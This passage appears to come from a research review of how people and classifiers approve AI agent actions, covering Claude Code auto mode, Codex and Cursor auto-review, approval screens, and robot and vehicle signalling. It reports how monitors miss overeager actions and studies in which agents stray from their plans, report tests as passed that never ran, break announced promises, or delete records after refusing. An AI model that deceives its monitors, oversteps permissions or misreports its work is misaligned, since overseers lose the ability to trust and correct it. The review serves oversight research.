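The consequence screen raised the catch rate from 45.0% with the plain prompt to 75.8%. But each decision took about twice as long, which would add about 14 minutes a day for someone who answers 50 prompts. People also refused 17 of the 120 harmless requests, up from 10 with the plain prompt. The consequence screen is worth the extra time for actions that could do serious harm, but probably not for routine ones.

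Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Approvals of harmful requests fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points with the consequence screen. The second drop is uncertain because it amounts to 29 approvals instead of 39, out of 120 for each screen, and only 20 people made the decisions for each screen. A few unusually careful people in one group could account for it.

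Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, after allowing for differences between people and between scenarios. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect under their statistical model, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement probably helps, but the data are also compatible with no effect. It made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen. A single statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

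Even with the plain prompt, these volunteers caught 45% of harmful requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's test. But half of the requests they saw were harmful, and judging requests was their only task. In ordinary work, where harmful requests are rare, people have much less reason to look closely. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk there, so the advantage of a better screen might shrink if people stop reading it.

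The statement also has to be accurate. In a separate test without human reviewers, the program that traces where files come from detected 89% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on its statements might well approve the violations it missed.

Tracing files doesn't reveal what a complicated command will do. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) first runs each command in an isolated copy of the computer and records the effects. Its tests used an automated approver, so they don't show whether people would make better decisions with that record. The evidence supports giving human reviewers more information about an action and its history, but there is weaker evidence for condensing that information into one statement.

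Zhong and colleagues instead postpone most of the decisions. Their program, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes to files until the end of a session, then lists them for the user to keep or discard. One review of the commands' effects replaces many prompts about the commands. YoloFS also shows the agent what each command changed. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage itself. In the other 3, the changes were still held for the user to review. Discarding changes can't undo the leak of a password, so YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files. The user also has to spot the harmful change in the final list.

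### Evidence that is cheap to check

People often miss mistakes in finished work even when they try to check it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent to write short Python functions. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions, but the participants fixed just 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence in their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

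The participants had not been idle. The researchers traced how far they got in each task:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Most of the failures came from checking the wrong thing. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's charges, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. If the agent had shown the second example with its result, people could have checked it in seconds.

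However, making evidence easier to find doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a display that linked each requirement to the text or screenshot supporting it. People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. But they judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, barely more than the 35 with the ordinary display. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. With so few participants, even the gain in speed is uncertain.

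The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own record showed as met, even if the record was wrong. The researchers suspect that these ticks made people overconfident. The ticks only repeat the agent's judgement, so designers should choose evidence that would look different if the agent had made a mistake, such as a balance that should be zero.

Diffs, which compare a file before and after a change, are evidence of this kind. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. This is only a correlation, since careful developers may both inspect diffs and review sensitive actions closely. Experiments have not yet shown that making evidence easier to check is enough to help people catch more problems, but it's a reasonable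 inference from where their checks go wrong.

### Testing the reviewers

People may become better reviewers once they learn what they have missed. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to the defect. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

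Seeing an agent fail may make people more careful only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the comparison is weak evidence of how quickly attention fades.

Companies could use planted errors to test whether their reviewers are still paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes sending reviewers incorrect requests that software blocks before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long people take to approve requests and how often they edit or refuse them. A company whose reviewers stopped only 3 of 20 planted errors would know its approval step was weak, even if every request had a signature. Telling reviewers about the errors they missed might also make them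 more attentive, but it could lead them to refuse more harmless requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automated systems erodes the skills reviewers need. They recommend slowing people down at important moments and rotating reviewers to protect their attention. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotation, but neither paper tests whether it works. Slowing people down at every prompt would probably lead more of them to turn the prompts off, so designers should do it only for the few actions that could do the most damage.

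## Automatic checks in place of a human approver

The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, while auto mode blocked most of them. An agent can therefore announce its actions to another program, which checks each one and involves a person only if it keeps refusing them. Fatigue doesn't affect the program, even after fifty checks. But it can use only what the user has written, and the user also knows things they never thought to write down.

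### How auto mode checks a command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, includes an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and proposes a command to delete a batch of them. In auto mode, the command goes through these steps:

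1. Claude Code compares it with the user's fixed rules, which can allow, block or require a prompt for particular commands. Auto mode ignores the broadest "allow" rules, such as one that permits any Python program.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because the user can review the edits later in the project's version history. Deleting branches from a server doesn't qualify.
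3. A language model called the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and answers only whether to block. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt. (It doesn't see the agent's own explanations, which could sway it.)
4. If the first answer is to allow the command, it runs. Otherwise, the classifier looks at the same material again, this time reasoning through the case before it decides.
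5. If the second answer is also to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the refusal.
6. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

The classifier should block this deletion because the request was vague, the command is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent could then delete only those, or ask the user which branches they meant.

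A scheduled job may have no person to return control to. In the March design, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the refused action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to do more than the user had authorised. A third set contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

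| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can release an action but can't block one that the first stage allowed. This reduces the number of ordinary actions blocked by mistake. Out of 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage would block about 850, and the second would release about 810 of those. But the second stage also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, which increases the number that are allowed.

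The tradeoff is easier to understand when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 checked actions are dangerous. With the first stage alone, the classifier would block about 9 of them along with 849 harmless ones, so only about one block in 90 would be justified. With both stages, it would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be justified. An agent would get much less done if it had to work around 849 needless blocks.

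The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

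Handing approval back to a person after repeated refusals doesn't help with actions the classifier wrongly allows, because only refusals count toward the limit. False blocks cluster in practice, so twenty can accumulate in fewer than the roughly 5,000 checked actions it would take if they were spread evenly at 0.4%. Anthropic says repeated refusals usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, such as which storage belongs to the company. The user is therefore prompted mainly when the classifier is too strict.

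### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. It reports a lower rate in auto mode at every level of severity.

A safety system selected these sessions, so they aren't a random sample. They also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The gap between the modes depends on how many sessions the system flagged in each, which the company doesn't say. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 sessions do serious harm in both modes, and the system flags all of them. If it flags 160 sessions per 1,000 in manual mode and 400 per 1,000 in auto mode, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the modes are equally dangerous. This could happen if the system also flags sessions in which auto mode blocked something alarming. A different flagging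 pattern could just as easily hide part of a real advantage for auto mode.

The result is consistent with auto mode being safer than the prompts people actually answer, but it can't establish that.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as a research preview for customers on Anthropic's Team plan, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

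By November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the default on every plan for sessions that a person starts in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Automated runs start in manual mode instead, as do sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. In an automated run, manual mode blocks any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for approval in advance.

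OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A second agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and asked the user after the other three, so users saw three questions instead of 720 approval prompts. In a separate test, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real overeager actions.

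Cursor's version can open files, such as a script the agent wants to run, before deciding. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Cursor makes it the default for new users. Microsoft's VS Code offers "Assisted permissions", in which a language model judges each action, but its *Manage approvals and permissions* lists manual approval as the default.

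The products differ most in what happens after a refusal:

| Product | When the user is brought in |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, or earlier if the agent chooses to ask |
| Codex | When the agent finds no safer way; its turn also ends after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |
| Cursor | When the agent still thinks the refused action makes sense |
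| VS Code | After every refusal |

VS Code's design asks the user about every doubtful action. If its check had auto mode's error rates and 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, as assumed earlier, the user would see about 48 prompts for those 10,000 actions. About one in six prompts would be for a dangerous action, compared with one in a thousand if every action required a prompt. The other designs save more time but rely on the agent to respond sensibly to a refusal.

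Codex also limits what the user can overrule. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again if its policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of refusal. Claude Code has a similar category of refusals for sending data outside the user's systems. To send the data anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

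### A sandbox or a second opinion

When auto mode launched, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protections are non-deterministic, so the same action may not always get the same answer. Willison wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections. In August, Willison pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and preferred to keep agents away from any data or tools that could cause harm.

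The companies concede much of this. Gomes and McPeak ran test cases repeatedly to find those that Cursor's classifier sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. Cursor's documentation says that the feature "is not a security boundary". Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees.

A sandbox can block all email, but it can't distinguish emails the user wants from those they don't. Anthropic also points out that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that any task needing network access weakens the isolation. The two methods work well together because the sandbox limits the damage when the classifier is wrong, and the classifier judges the actions that have to leave the sandbox. In OpenAI's example, the sandbox handled about 93% of the actions without the reviewer.

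Even with both, Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The March article describes auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

Some customers already divide their work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro uses auto mode for all coding but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out.

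### What is lost when nobody asks the user

An approval prompt records that a particular person agreed to a particular action. In auto mode, the user has at most agreed to the mode. Vonk (2026) had turned on auto mode by choice and accepted responsibility for the results, but points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. The Gusto engineer thinks users are still responsible for whatever happens. That is reasonable for a cloud engineer who knows when to turn auto mode off, but much less so for a beginner who has never seen the other modes.

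Part of this accountability was already nominal, since someone who approves a deletion without reading the prompt takes responsibility for it in name only. A company can establish responsibility more firmly by deciding who sets the agent's rules and who reads its records. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, administrators made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The manager responsible for the platform told Vorwerck that records of what the agents do are a large part of why the company trusts them.

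Users also know less about what happens on their own systems. A prompt shows them a command and what it will change before it runs, even if they approve it too readily. In auto mode, a finished session may show only a line such as "Ran 3 shell commands", which the user has to expand to see the commands. Anthropic's documentation explains how to review the actions the classifier refused, but a user who wants to know why a file has disappeared has to search the full transcript for the actions it allowed.

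Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee independent judgement, however. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts study data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured for each of four analytical decisions. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, yet most remembered what they had decided. Being consulted may therefore help people know what happened even when it does little to change the outcome. The study didn't include analysts whom the agent never consulted, so it can't show how much such analysts would have missed.

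Some users may not realise that the prompts have gone. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that a pre-ticked box on one approval prompt had switched them to automatic review. Cursor acknowledged that this wasn't clear enough about consent.

The hardest thing to replace is the user's chance to object for a reason they never stated. The classifier can recognise that a command deletes files, but not that the user was keeping those files for a colleague. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, so the user is less likely to mention such reasons.

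Anthropic's remedy is for users to write down what they want. A rule can require the agent to ask the user before it uploads code to a shared project, even in auto mode, but the rule matches the wording of the command and misses an upload written another way. A user can also tell the agent not to upload anything. The classifier enforces that instruction only while it stays in the conversation, whereas a rule that blocks the command remains in force afterward. Garner Health's platform manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

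Written rules also have to be updated as the product changes. In March, the default rules that Willison quoted blocked uploads straight to a project's main branch because such uploads bypass review by colleagues. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed these uploads as allowed by default. A team that had relied on the old default would now need its own rule to block them.

People often discover what they want only when they see a proposal, as the participants who edited Magentic-UI's plans did. Claude Code lets users approve a plan and then leave the individual actions to auto mode. Users then review the work at the point where they seem most willing to object, since they refuse plans far more often than single actions. But planning is a separate mode, so users who accept the default settings start without it.

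## Announcements that are wrong, misleading or exploited

A user who approves a plan and leaves the individual actions to auto mode relies on the agent to follow the plan. The agent may do something else by mistake. Some systems can also gain by misleading the people who watch them, and people who know exactly what a machine will do can exploit it.

### Announced July 4, clicked July 9

Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents and found that the agents' most common error was carrying out a different step from the one they had listed. In a travel booking, for example, the agent listed a click on July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected, so anyone who read only the list would have thought the date was right.

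Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, compared the decisions that language models stated while playing poker with the moves they then made, and found almost no mismatch. At first, a program looked for the stated decision by searching the models' free-form reasoning for phrases such as "should raise". The decision it found differed from the move 26.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models had to write their decision on a separate, labelled line, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Most of the apparent mismatch came from the search method. If a model's reasoning discussed calling before settling on a raise, for example, it mentioned both moves, and the program often picked the wrong one.

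The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A poker move is one word from a short list, so little can go wrong between the decision and the move. To pick a date on a web page, an agent has to turn "July 4" into a position on the screen, and it may click the wrong square. A dedicated booking tool should prevent most such errors, because the agent gives it the date directly.

Wang did find a gap one step earlier, between a model's reasoning and its decision. In a separate test, Haiku wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, the rule for choosing an action and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance was below the price, raise if it was more than 0.05 above, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance at 0.42 and the price at 0.167 and restated the rule correctly, but then called when the rule required a raise.

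Misapplied rules like this accounted for 33.4% of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, but only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Haiku was more cautious than the rule required in 99.5% of its misapplications. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of its decisions to 6.8%.

The decision an agent states is a better guide to its next action than the explanation it gives. If a coding agent explains that it will remove only old files and then proposes a command that deletes the whole folder, the user should expect the agent to run that command.

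### Plans that change and promises no one can keep

A plan covers many actions, so an agent has more opportunities to depart from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' stated plans with logs of what they did in 2,646 real coding sessions. On average, the agents left 27.7% of the planned steps undone.

That figure is rough because the researchers used a language model to pick out the planned steps, and about 19% of the steps in a sample they checked by hand were not in the agent's text. They also compared only broad types of action, such as reading a file or running a command, so an agent that edited the wrong file could still count as following its plan.

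An agent may have good reason to drop a planned step, because it learns more about a task as it works. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code afterwards when it had strayed further from its plan. But a user who approved the plan may want to know what changed, and the agent's final report is a poor source because reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work, so the two may match even when the agent did something different. The log is a better check. For example, one agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed that it had never run any.

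Systems sometimes promise actions they cannot take. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it, for example, can't remind anyone to pay the rent tomorrow. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to 293 requests for such later actions. Four small open-weight models, with no tools and no information about their limits, gave a false assurance in 45.9% of replies: in 37.2% they promised something they could not do, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done it already. A user who believes either kind of reply may not set an alarm.

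OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies, but it graded all the replies, including its own. A comparison with human graders suggested that it graded somewhat too strictly. Even if every doubtful failure counted as acceptable, the small models' failure rate would be at least 31.5%.

A scheduling tool reduced the small models' failures to 14.8%, but the models still sometimes promised a reminder without using the tool to create it. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies, and the table shows the changes in percentage points.

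| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can't do after its reply | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking and rewriting the reply worked best, but this only makes it honest. The user learns that no reminder exists and still has to set one. A stronger design would withhold "I'll remind you" until the scheduler had confirmed the reminder.

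### A display that lights up when the car isn't stopping

A false signal on a car can put someone in danger within seconds. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested this with 60 people in a walk-in simulator. In each trial, the participant wanted to cross a one-lane road as a driverless car came round a bend at about 48 km/h. Some of the cars that gave way signalled this with a pulsing white light band, and the researchers had explained what the light meant.

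In the first 36 trials, the light came on 18 times, and the car gave way each time it did. In the 37th, the light came on when the car was 38 metres, or about 2.8 seconds, from the participant, but the car drove on at a steady speed. In that trial, 35% of the participants walked onto the road.

The light probably caused this, because participants had almost never stepped out when a car kept its speed and showed no light. They were also not unusually reckless, since the researchers had already excluded seven participants who repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not giving way.

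In the earlier trials, half of the participants had seen the light come on one second before the car began to brake. The others had seen it come on one second after, so they could always see the car slowing first. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the second group to be more careful when the light was wrong, but found no significant difference. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

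After the false signal, participants trusted the car less and felt in more danger. These effects may not last. Kaleefathullah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Holländer and colleagues in which trust fell sharply after an incorrect display but recovered immediately afterwards.

People may behave differently when a real car could hit them, and all the participants were between 18 and 35. If the 35% figure held on real streets, a display that was wrong once in every 100,000 uses would give 10 false signals per million uses, and three or four people would step out into danger. A more reliable display gives fewer false signals, but it also gives people less reason to check whether the car is slowing.

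### Movement that hides the goal

A robot's movement can mislead people too. A planner can use the observer model behind legible motion to encourage a wrong guess about the robot's goal. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, describe three ways of doing this that Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2014:

- **Exaggerating** motion is as legible as possible, but for a decoy goal.
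- **Switching** motion repeatedly picks a goal at random and moves legibly toward it.
- **Ambiguous** motion keeps the possible goals equally likely.

The earlier two-cup example shows the drawbacks of two of these methods. The arm starts at (0, 0) and is moving to cup B at (1, 3), and cup A is at (−1, 3).

| Route to B | Probability of B at that point | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|
| Legible, through (1, 1) | 0.70 | 8% |
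| Ambiguous, through (0, 2) | 0.50 | 8% |
| Exaggerated toward A, through (−1, 1) | 0.30 | 34% |

The ambiguous route hides the goal for more than half of the movement and is no longer than the legible one. A route that suggests the wrong cup requires a much larger detour.

Yammanuru and colleagues designed a planner to reveal a robot's goal to some observers and hide it from others, which could be useful in games or military operations. Each observer has a region they can see and a weight between −1 and 1, with negative weights for people who should not learn the goal. The planner aims for a high legibility score for friendly observers and a high illegibility score, which is 1 minus legibility, for adversaries.

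If a friend and an adversary both see the robot's whole path and are weighted equally, their scores always add up to 1, so no route is better than any other. The robot can treat them differently only if they see different parts of its path. It can move clearly toward its goal where the friend is watching, then stay out of the adversary's sight or head for a decoy while the adversary can see it. In some cases, misleading the adversary while visible worked better than hiding.

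Such a planner would be dangerous in a shared workspace if it treated a bystander as an adversary. Someone who misjudges where a robot is going may step into its path. They also cannot tell from the movement alone whether the robot's designer meant to inform or mislead them.

### Statements that cost nothing

Words are easier to fake than movements because a speaker doesn't have to take a detour to mislead. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it takes no money or effort to make and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied how much a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker knows more than the listener and has different goals.

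A standard version of their model can describe an agent reporting to its user. Suppose the agent knows how dangerous a command is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The user wants the level of checking to match the danger, and the agent wants it to be lower by an amount b, perhaps because checks slow it down. For each of them, going above their preferred level is as bad as falling below it by the same amount.

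If the user believed exact numbers, the agent would always understate the danger, so the user has no reason to believe them. Vaguer statements can still be credible. With b = 0.1, the agent can honestly indicate only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The line between these two categories is at 0.5 + 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, the line reaches the top of the scale, and the user learns nothing from the agent's statements.

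In the extreme case, an agent's goal is to get every command run, so it describes every command as safe. If 1% of its commands are harmful, 1% of those it describes as safe are harmful too, so the descriptions don't help the user tell harmful commands from safe ones.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether language models stick to non-binding announcements. Nine models played six simple games in which each player announced a move and then privately chose one. In one game, the players share a lake and can each catch up to five fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three fish per player. If three players all announce a catch of two, one can take five without exceeding the limit or reducing the others' catch.

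The models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group and 38.4% of the opportunities to gain at its expense. In most cases, their written reasoning showed little sign that they recognised they were breaking a promise.

However, the researchers had assigned the announcements and prompted the models to maximise their own payout. The results show that an announcement does little to restrain a model when its instructions reward acting differently and it faces no penalty for doing so, but they don't show that agents routinely break promises they chose to make in ordinary work.

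An agent's explanations are statements of this kind, which is why Anthropic hides them from auto mode's classifier. Otherwise, the agent could argue that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier, or that a file definitely belonged to it, and the classifier might allow the action as a result. The classifier also evaluates what a command does, so if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier judges the program's effects.

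In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its commands. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The user's words therefore help show what the user wants, but the agent's words seem to do more harm than good.

If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, a classifier that ignores the results of commands can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. A record of where the number came from would help, if ordinary software kept it and the agent could not edit it. Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen gave human reviewers this kind of history.

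### Tying the action to the announcement

Nobody has to trust a binding announcement, because the system can do only what it announced. In Shi and colleagues' games, a player's announcement would be binding if the software automatically played the announced move.

When a user approves a command, a program can compute a short digital fingerprint of the command's exact text and every file it uses. The program computes the fingerprint again just before running the command. If even one character has changed, the fingerprints won't match, and the user has to approve the new version.

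Without such a mechanism, an agent's actions can contradict what it says. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked seven older models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in words, but four of those then used their tools anyway. In one case, the agent read the database several times and then tried to run code to remove the record. This was a small pilot, with one attempt per model in each test condition, and reading the file also counted as a failure.

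The researchers propose a check that compares each action with what the agent has said and stops the agent if the two conflict. When they applied the check to their recorded failures, it flagged every unsafe action in time. This was an easy test because they had built the check from the same program that scored the experiment.

Binding an approval to a script's fingerprint doesn't cover code that the script downloads while it runs. It also doesn't guarantee that a plain-language description matches the command, so software should generate the description from the command instead of letting the agent write it. Even when the binding works, a user can approve a harmful action by mistake. Attackers can also target the approval dialog, so designers have to protect it as well as the command.

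Plans are harder to bind because they leave out most of the details. A program could instead turn an approved plan into limits on access. If the plan is to read the March budget and send it to the accountant, the agent could open only that file and write only to the accountant's address. It could still phrase the email badly, but it couldn't send the payroll file to someone else.

A car's designers could let its signal light come on only once the car has begun to brake. This would have prevented the false signal in Kaleefathullah and colleagues' experiment, though it would give pedestrians less advance notice. The car could still stop braking after the light came on, so the designers would also need to limit when it may speed up again. These restrictions seem safer than relying on pedestrians to compare the light with the car's speed, since many of the participants apparently didn't.

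### Stepping out in front of cars that always yield

People can also take advantage of a perfectly reliable announcement. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, the researcher Adam Millard-Ball compares a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. At most crossings today, pedestrians give way even when they have priority, because they would be hurt far worse in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. If a driverless car always stops for people, pedestrians no longer have to doubt whether it will stop.

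A simple calculation shows how much the doubt matters. Let p be the probability that the car yields, V the value to the pedestrian of crossing now, and L the loss from being hit. If waiting is worth zero, stepping out is worthwhile when:

pV > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (L + V)

This has the same form as the threshold for deciding whether a program should act without asking. With illustrative values of L = 100,000 and V = 10, p must be above 0.9999, so the pedestrian should step out only if the car fails to yield in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 cases.

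| How often the car fails to yield | Expected value of stepping out |
|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 | −90 |
| Once in 10,000 | about 0 |
| Once in 1,000,000 | +9.9 |

A small change in reliability can therefore reverse a pedestrian's decision. The threshold depends on what pedestrians believe, so they may wait at first and start stepping out once they have seen enough cars stop.

Millard-Ball's argument applies only when the car can see the pedestrian and has room to brake. At 48 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 13 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. It will hit someone who steps out 10 metres ahead, even if it is programmed to yield.

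Pedestrians also need to know which cars are driverless. If most cars on a street have human drivers, stepping out in front of an unidentified car is risky. A marker lamp would show pedestrians which cars are likely to stop, but someone who trusted a lamp on a car that can't drive itself could be killed.

Millard-Ball expects people to cross freely in cities full of driverless cars, which could make neighbourhoods better for walking. This would slow the cars' passengers down, and UC Santa Cruz reports that Millard-Ball thinks the delays may discourage people from adopting the cars. Scientific American warns that traffic could become chaotic instead of smoother as pedestrians learn how the cars behave.

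A questionnaire by Deb and colleagues (2017) and a video analysis by Madigan and colleagues (2019) also suggested that pedestrians may take advantage of automated vehicles once they understand that the vehicles give way. Both studies came before robotaxis were common on city streets. A more direct test of the prediction would be to count how often people step out in front of driverless and ordinary cars at the same crossings.

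Operators can't solve the problem by making their cars yield less reliably. In the example, a car would have to fail to yield more than once in 10,000 times to deter pedestrians, so it would sometimes hit people. A penalty for stepping out would be less dangerous. A fine worth 100 units that police imposed one time in five would cost the pedestrian 20 units on average, more than the 10 units gained by crossing. But fines would also punish people who step out by mistake and undo much of the benefit to walkers.

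A car could also creep forward to make pedestrians doubt whether it will stop. If the car would always yield, this movement is a bluff. The bluff may work for a while, but it makes the car's movement a less reliable signal, and pedestrians depend on movement more than on any lamp.

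## Laws and guidance that require advance notice or approval

People often use the word "transparency" for several legal duties, only one of which requires a system to announce its actions in advance. Suppose an insurance company's software agent answers customers' emails and is about to delete a folder of old claims. Each duty would have a different effect:

| Duty | Effect in this case | When |
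|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Customers learn that they are writing to an AI | By the first reply |
| Explanation or logging | A record shows what the agent deleted and why | After the deletion |
| Human oversight | An employee can monitor the agent and stop it | While it works |
| Announcement | The employee learns what the agent will delete | Before the deletion |

Even if a company fulfilled every duty except announcement, its employees might learn of the deletion only from the log, and so not know they had a reason to press the stop button until it was too late.

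### Machines that must communicate their planned actions

The clearest legal requirement to announce actions is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It sets safety requirements for robots and other machines sold in the EU, and most of it applies from 20 January 2027. Section 1.1.6(g) of Annex III covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must design such a machine to tell operators about its "planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why)" in a way they can understand.

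The regulation doesn't specify a method or a minimum amount of notice. The same section lists words, gestures, facial expressions and body movement as ways for a machine to respond to people, so a spoken message or a movement that shows what the machine is about to do could presumably count as notice.

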